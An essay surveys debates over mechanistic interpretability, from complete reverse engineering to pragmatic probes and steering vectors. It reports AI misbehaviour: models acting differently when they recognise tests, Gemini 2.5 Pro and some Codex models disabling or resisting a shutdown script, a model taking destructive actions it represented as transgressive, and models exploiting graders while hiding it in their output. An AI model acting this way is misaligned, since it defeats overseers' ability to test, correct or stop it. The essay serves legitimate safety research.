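Thompson and Layzell never found out how their evolved circuit measured the length of a pulse, but they could still give good reasons to expect it to keep working. Researchers disagree about whether such incomplete explanations are enough for large language models. Some want to explain a network in full, because an unwanted behaviour could come from any part they have not explained. Others think it is more useful to answer particular questions about a model and leave the rest unexplained. Some critics think reverse engineering is the wrong approach, either because trained networks have no explanation people could use, or because it would be better to build systems people understand from the start.

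### Why some researchers want a complete explanation

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that many worries about AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. Programmers write the lines a video game character speaks, but nobody programs a language model's choices directly, so its developers struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Testing a model from the outside is least helpful for detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may reveal something but is "very obviously unreliable". Developers also have to discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, one at a time. Amodei suggests they might be able to block them all if they could see the mechanism.

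Amodei's own goal is more modest than the complete explanation this reasoning seems to require. He wants a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of problems, and he calls progress "not an all-or-nothing matter". Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, it had found at most about 3% of them.

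Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, goes further and defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse-weight networks, compares this to debugging a program. Printing a few values on each run gives the programmer only a little information at a time, and it is often misleading. A debugger lets her look at the program's internal state directly, and she may suddenly notice several false assumptions she did not know she was making. Gao thinks looking inside matters most when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be hiding its aims.

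His other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety measure works cannot tell which changes would break it. He compares them to someone who fixes broken software by switching "vaguely relevant sounding config options" on and off until it runs again.

Gao accepts that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but says researchers can still measure progress towards it. In one test, they replace a model's real activations with those that a written explanation predicts, then check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers have to start with easier tests and gradually make them harder. He is encouraged by how much simpler explanations have become. In 2022, an account of how GPT-2 chooses between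 Mary and John needed more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs. In his team's sparse networks, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head has 64 channels) can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new networks to be easy to interpret instead of interpreting an existing one.

A reader of Gao's post argued that if developers find an internal signal of bad behaviour and train the model until the signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. Developers who understood the cause could correct it directly, and a deeper explanation might also be harder to fool. This seems a stronger reason for seeking a deep understanding than the debugger comparison, because a simple detector could work well in every test and still fail once developers started training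 against it.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and found that most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. It now chooses a problem that will matter for much more powerful AI and looks for a "proxy task", a version of the problem that it can measure on a current model.

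The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the model's rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result said little about what it would do in real use. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by using a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they can add or subtract while the model runs. They recorded the activations for a prompt about being in a test and for one about talking to a real user, and took the difference:

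v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations during the safety tests:

a′ = a − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With this change, Sonnet behaved badly in about 8% of cases. One pair of prompts was enough to find the vector, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years. Nobody had to explain how Sonnet recognised a test.

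The 8% still needs some interpretation. Google DeepMind's team points out that the vector could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check.

The team had learned to prefer practical tests through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls that he learned little from the first half of that year, because nobody knew how much a slightly lower error mattered. Testing the autoencoders on practical tasks gave clearer results. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but steering vectors and probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or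 change. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to probes, a "really boring technique" in which a small classifier reads one property from a model's activations.

Sometimes researchers don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would cause it to be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This explanation does not cover every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.

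Yona sets a time limit for each idea when he analyses software. Nanda's team similarly aims to decide within two weeks whether an exploratory project is worth continuing.

Critics thought this would discourage the most important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have planned around the uses of theories they had not yet invented, and that everyone in the field seemed to have given up. On whether it is giving up, the team's answer begins with "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making powerful AI safe, which it thinks does not require complete reverse engineering. It also wants some researchers to keep pursuing the more ambitious goal, as "one bet among several", if they are judged by what their methods achieve on real tasks.

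*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to that condition because methods that look inside a model have to compete with easier methods that do not. Research then survives if it improves a score, even if nobody understands more as a result. The danger is real, although the team does accept tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

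### Doubts about reverse engineering itself

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are complex systems, in which vast numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part shows. Meteorologists predict the weather, another complex system, without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if a paragraph were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. They cite a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

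They also think a shorter explanation would leave out important details. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often arise in such cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the field's practical returns as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. When researchers used a different collection of text, it responded most strongly to other kinds. In another example, a DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing in May 2025, before the work on Sonnet 4.5, but that work subtracted only a single vector, which is weak evidence that detailed reverse engineering is useful.

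Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and using these to detect or change traits such as honesty. This approach, called representation engineering, includes methods like the one Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5. They therefore recommend some of the same work as Google DeepMind's team, although they expect less from studying small components.

Engineers could also start with a less capable system that they understand and try to improve it, rather than reverse-engineer a capable one that nobody understands. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a compromise between the two, training networks under constraints that make them easier to read. If the constraints don't make the networks much less capable, this may be a more practical way to get systems that people can audit.

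People may not understand a system even if they built it deliberately. Large programs with good comments still have bugs that their programmers never foresaw, and somebody has to work out what the finished program does. If the main obstacle to understanding a neural network is that the explanation is too complicated for people to take in, engineers who deliberately build a comparable system will face it too. Names and documentation would help them considerably, but they have not yet built such a system.

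Developers can also control what a model learns without being able to interpret the resulting network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that removed dangerous biological information from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This is good evidence that developers can prevent some problems without explaining any mechanism. But filtering the training data works only for dangers they can identify in advance, and a model with internet access might look the information up.

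### Is there a compact explanation to find?

The contrast between terabytes and a paragraph is less decisive than it sounds. Nobody could explain an operating system in a paragraph, but a programmer can learn how one part works by reading its code. An explanation of a network could also be very long, provided people could use it one piece at a time. Hinton's remark is limited in the same way, because it counts only against simple rules, not long ones.

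However, using one piece at a time may be harder with a network. A critic of Gao's proposal replied that to answer even one question with certainty, an analyst would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change the answer. Also, when an analyst disables one component, others may partly take over its work, so the component looks less important than it was. The critic had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of this "self-repair".

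Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the hypothesis that networks "contain implicit explanations which can be extracted and understood". The evidence so far fits a more mixed picture described by Google DeepMind's team, in which networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, along with a "long tail" of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Larger sparse autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in their error. The split of the weights by Bushnaq and colleagues, which lost what the model had learned late in training, also fits this picture.

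Even the sparse networks fit this description. Gao writes that neurons or connections picked at random from the whole network are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. If larger models are similar, researchers could briefly explain why a model usually does something without being able to say what it does in every unusual case. That would be enough for many of the questions Google DeepMind's team asks, but not for Gao, and it would leave out the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

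A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised another possibility, that researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small sets and explain the network's behaviour on each, yet find no single explanation that holds for all of them. Attribution graphs already have this problem, since each one explains a single prompt.

### What a partial explanation can rule out

An analyst can show that a model has a problem without explaining the rest of the model, but showing that it has no problems is much harder. Barez and colleagues imagine a report that finds no mechanism for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations, though such a mechanism could easily be in the other 70%.

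A simple calculation shows how little such a search can prove. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a deceptive mechanism, that it is equally likely to be anywhere, and that she would certainly recognise it. If she examines 30% of the model and finds nothing, the probability falls only to

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

If she examines 90%, it falls to 1.1%. Both figures are optimistic, because researchers study the clearest structure first, and training against a detector could push unwanted behaviour into the parts nobody can read. Researchers also have no reliable way to measure what share of a model's computations they have explained.

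Barez and colleagues therefore want analysts to state what they covered. An analyst should report, for example, finding no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest scores, rather than claim that none exists. They also recommend combining such findings with tests of behaviour. The advice is sensible, but following it means giving up the strongest reason for looking inside a network, which was to learn how it would behave on inputs that nobody had tested.

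Explaining every part of a network would not be enough if the explanation were wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the algorithm that these networks learn. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. These mistakes occurred even though the networks were tiny and the researchers had complete access to them, so similar mistakes are likely in large models.

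Formal verification can also make a narrow claim much stronger. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that very small changes to an input can make a circuit stop matching the model. The paper uses neural network verification to find circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs, including untested ones. These guarantees resemble the equivalence proofs that chip analysts use and have a similar weakness, because they apply only to the range that someone chose. A developer could still use them to support a limited safety claim if the dangerous inputs were easy to specify.

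Partial knowledge can also mislead people who use it to change a model. When they disable what looks like the whole mechanism for a behaviour, a backup may take over. Steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from those researchers used to find them. Barez and colleagues note that a vector that has stopped working gives no error message, so developers have to keep checking its effect.

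### Interpretability in model assessments

Developers already use these methods on models they release. Anthropic reports some of the results in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that covers overly aggressive actions and large-scale monitoring during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An automatic system regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged some of them using features for deception, cheating and awareness of being tested.

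In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. This matters because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different correction from one that represents the rule and breaks it anyway. However, researchers directly observe only that certain features are active. Calling the model "aware" depends on having labelled those features correctly, which Ameisen and colleagues found difficult even for arithmetic.

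Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on the same system card, describes a finding about coding tasks on which models are especially likely to try to trick the grader. In about 24% of training episodes, the model's activations showed signs that it represented being graded, but its written output almost never mentioned this. In 6%, it was actively exploiting the grader. The effect was mainly on how the model presented its work rather than on the code itself. Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of this, so it is a good example of what partial interpretability can add.

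Amodei describes an exercise in which a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's team considers this kind of exercise valuable but imperfect. The investigators also had training data in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of them could succeed by searching the text cleverly, but a real flaw might leave no such documents.

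It is also unclear how often looking inside a network beats simpler methods. Barez and colleagues report that prompting a model often controls its behaviour better than changing its activations, and that current tools for reading activations do not clearly help AI agents that investigate other models. But internal features have sometimes revealed that a model was becoming misaligned during training before behavioural tests did. Interpretability may therefore be most useful for problems that do not yet show in a model's behaviour, or that the model does not mention.

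### The cost of larger models

Explaining a network completely takes more computation as the network grows, and Barez and colleagues think current methods can't do it for the largest models. Training the cross-layer transcoders for attribution graphs can alone take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters. Training networks to be readable from the start also takes a lot of computation, and Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that the amount will fall enough to make this practical for the most advanced models.

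Barez and colleagues describe a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers hold back useful systems while they wait for an explanation that may never come. They would generally let developers release a model that meets well-defined practical standards, with exceptions for areas where mistakes could do great harm. Amodei worries more about developers deploying systems before anyone understands them. He expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, perhaps before interpretability is ready, and considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He suggests that democracies could use a lead of one or two years in AI to give interpretability research time to catch up.

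AI agents may reduce the human labour of reverse-engineering a network, as they already have for old ciphers and small networks. One supporter of Gao's approach counts on this, arguing that research that looks limited now could produce useful results after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI. Agents would still need computing power, and people would still have to decide whether to believe an explanation too long for anyone to read.

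Gao hopes to reduce the resources needed by starting small. He plans to explain a model as capable as GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, look for recurring patterns in it, and use them to make the methods efficient enough for GPT-2. The reduction would depend on how many of those patterns larger networks share.
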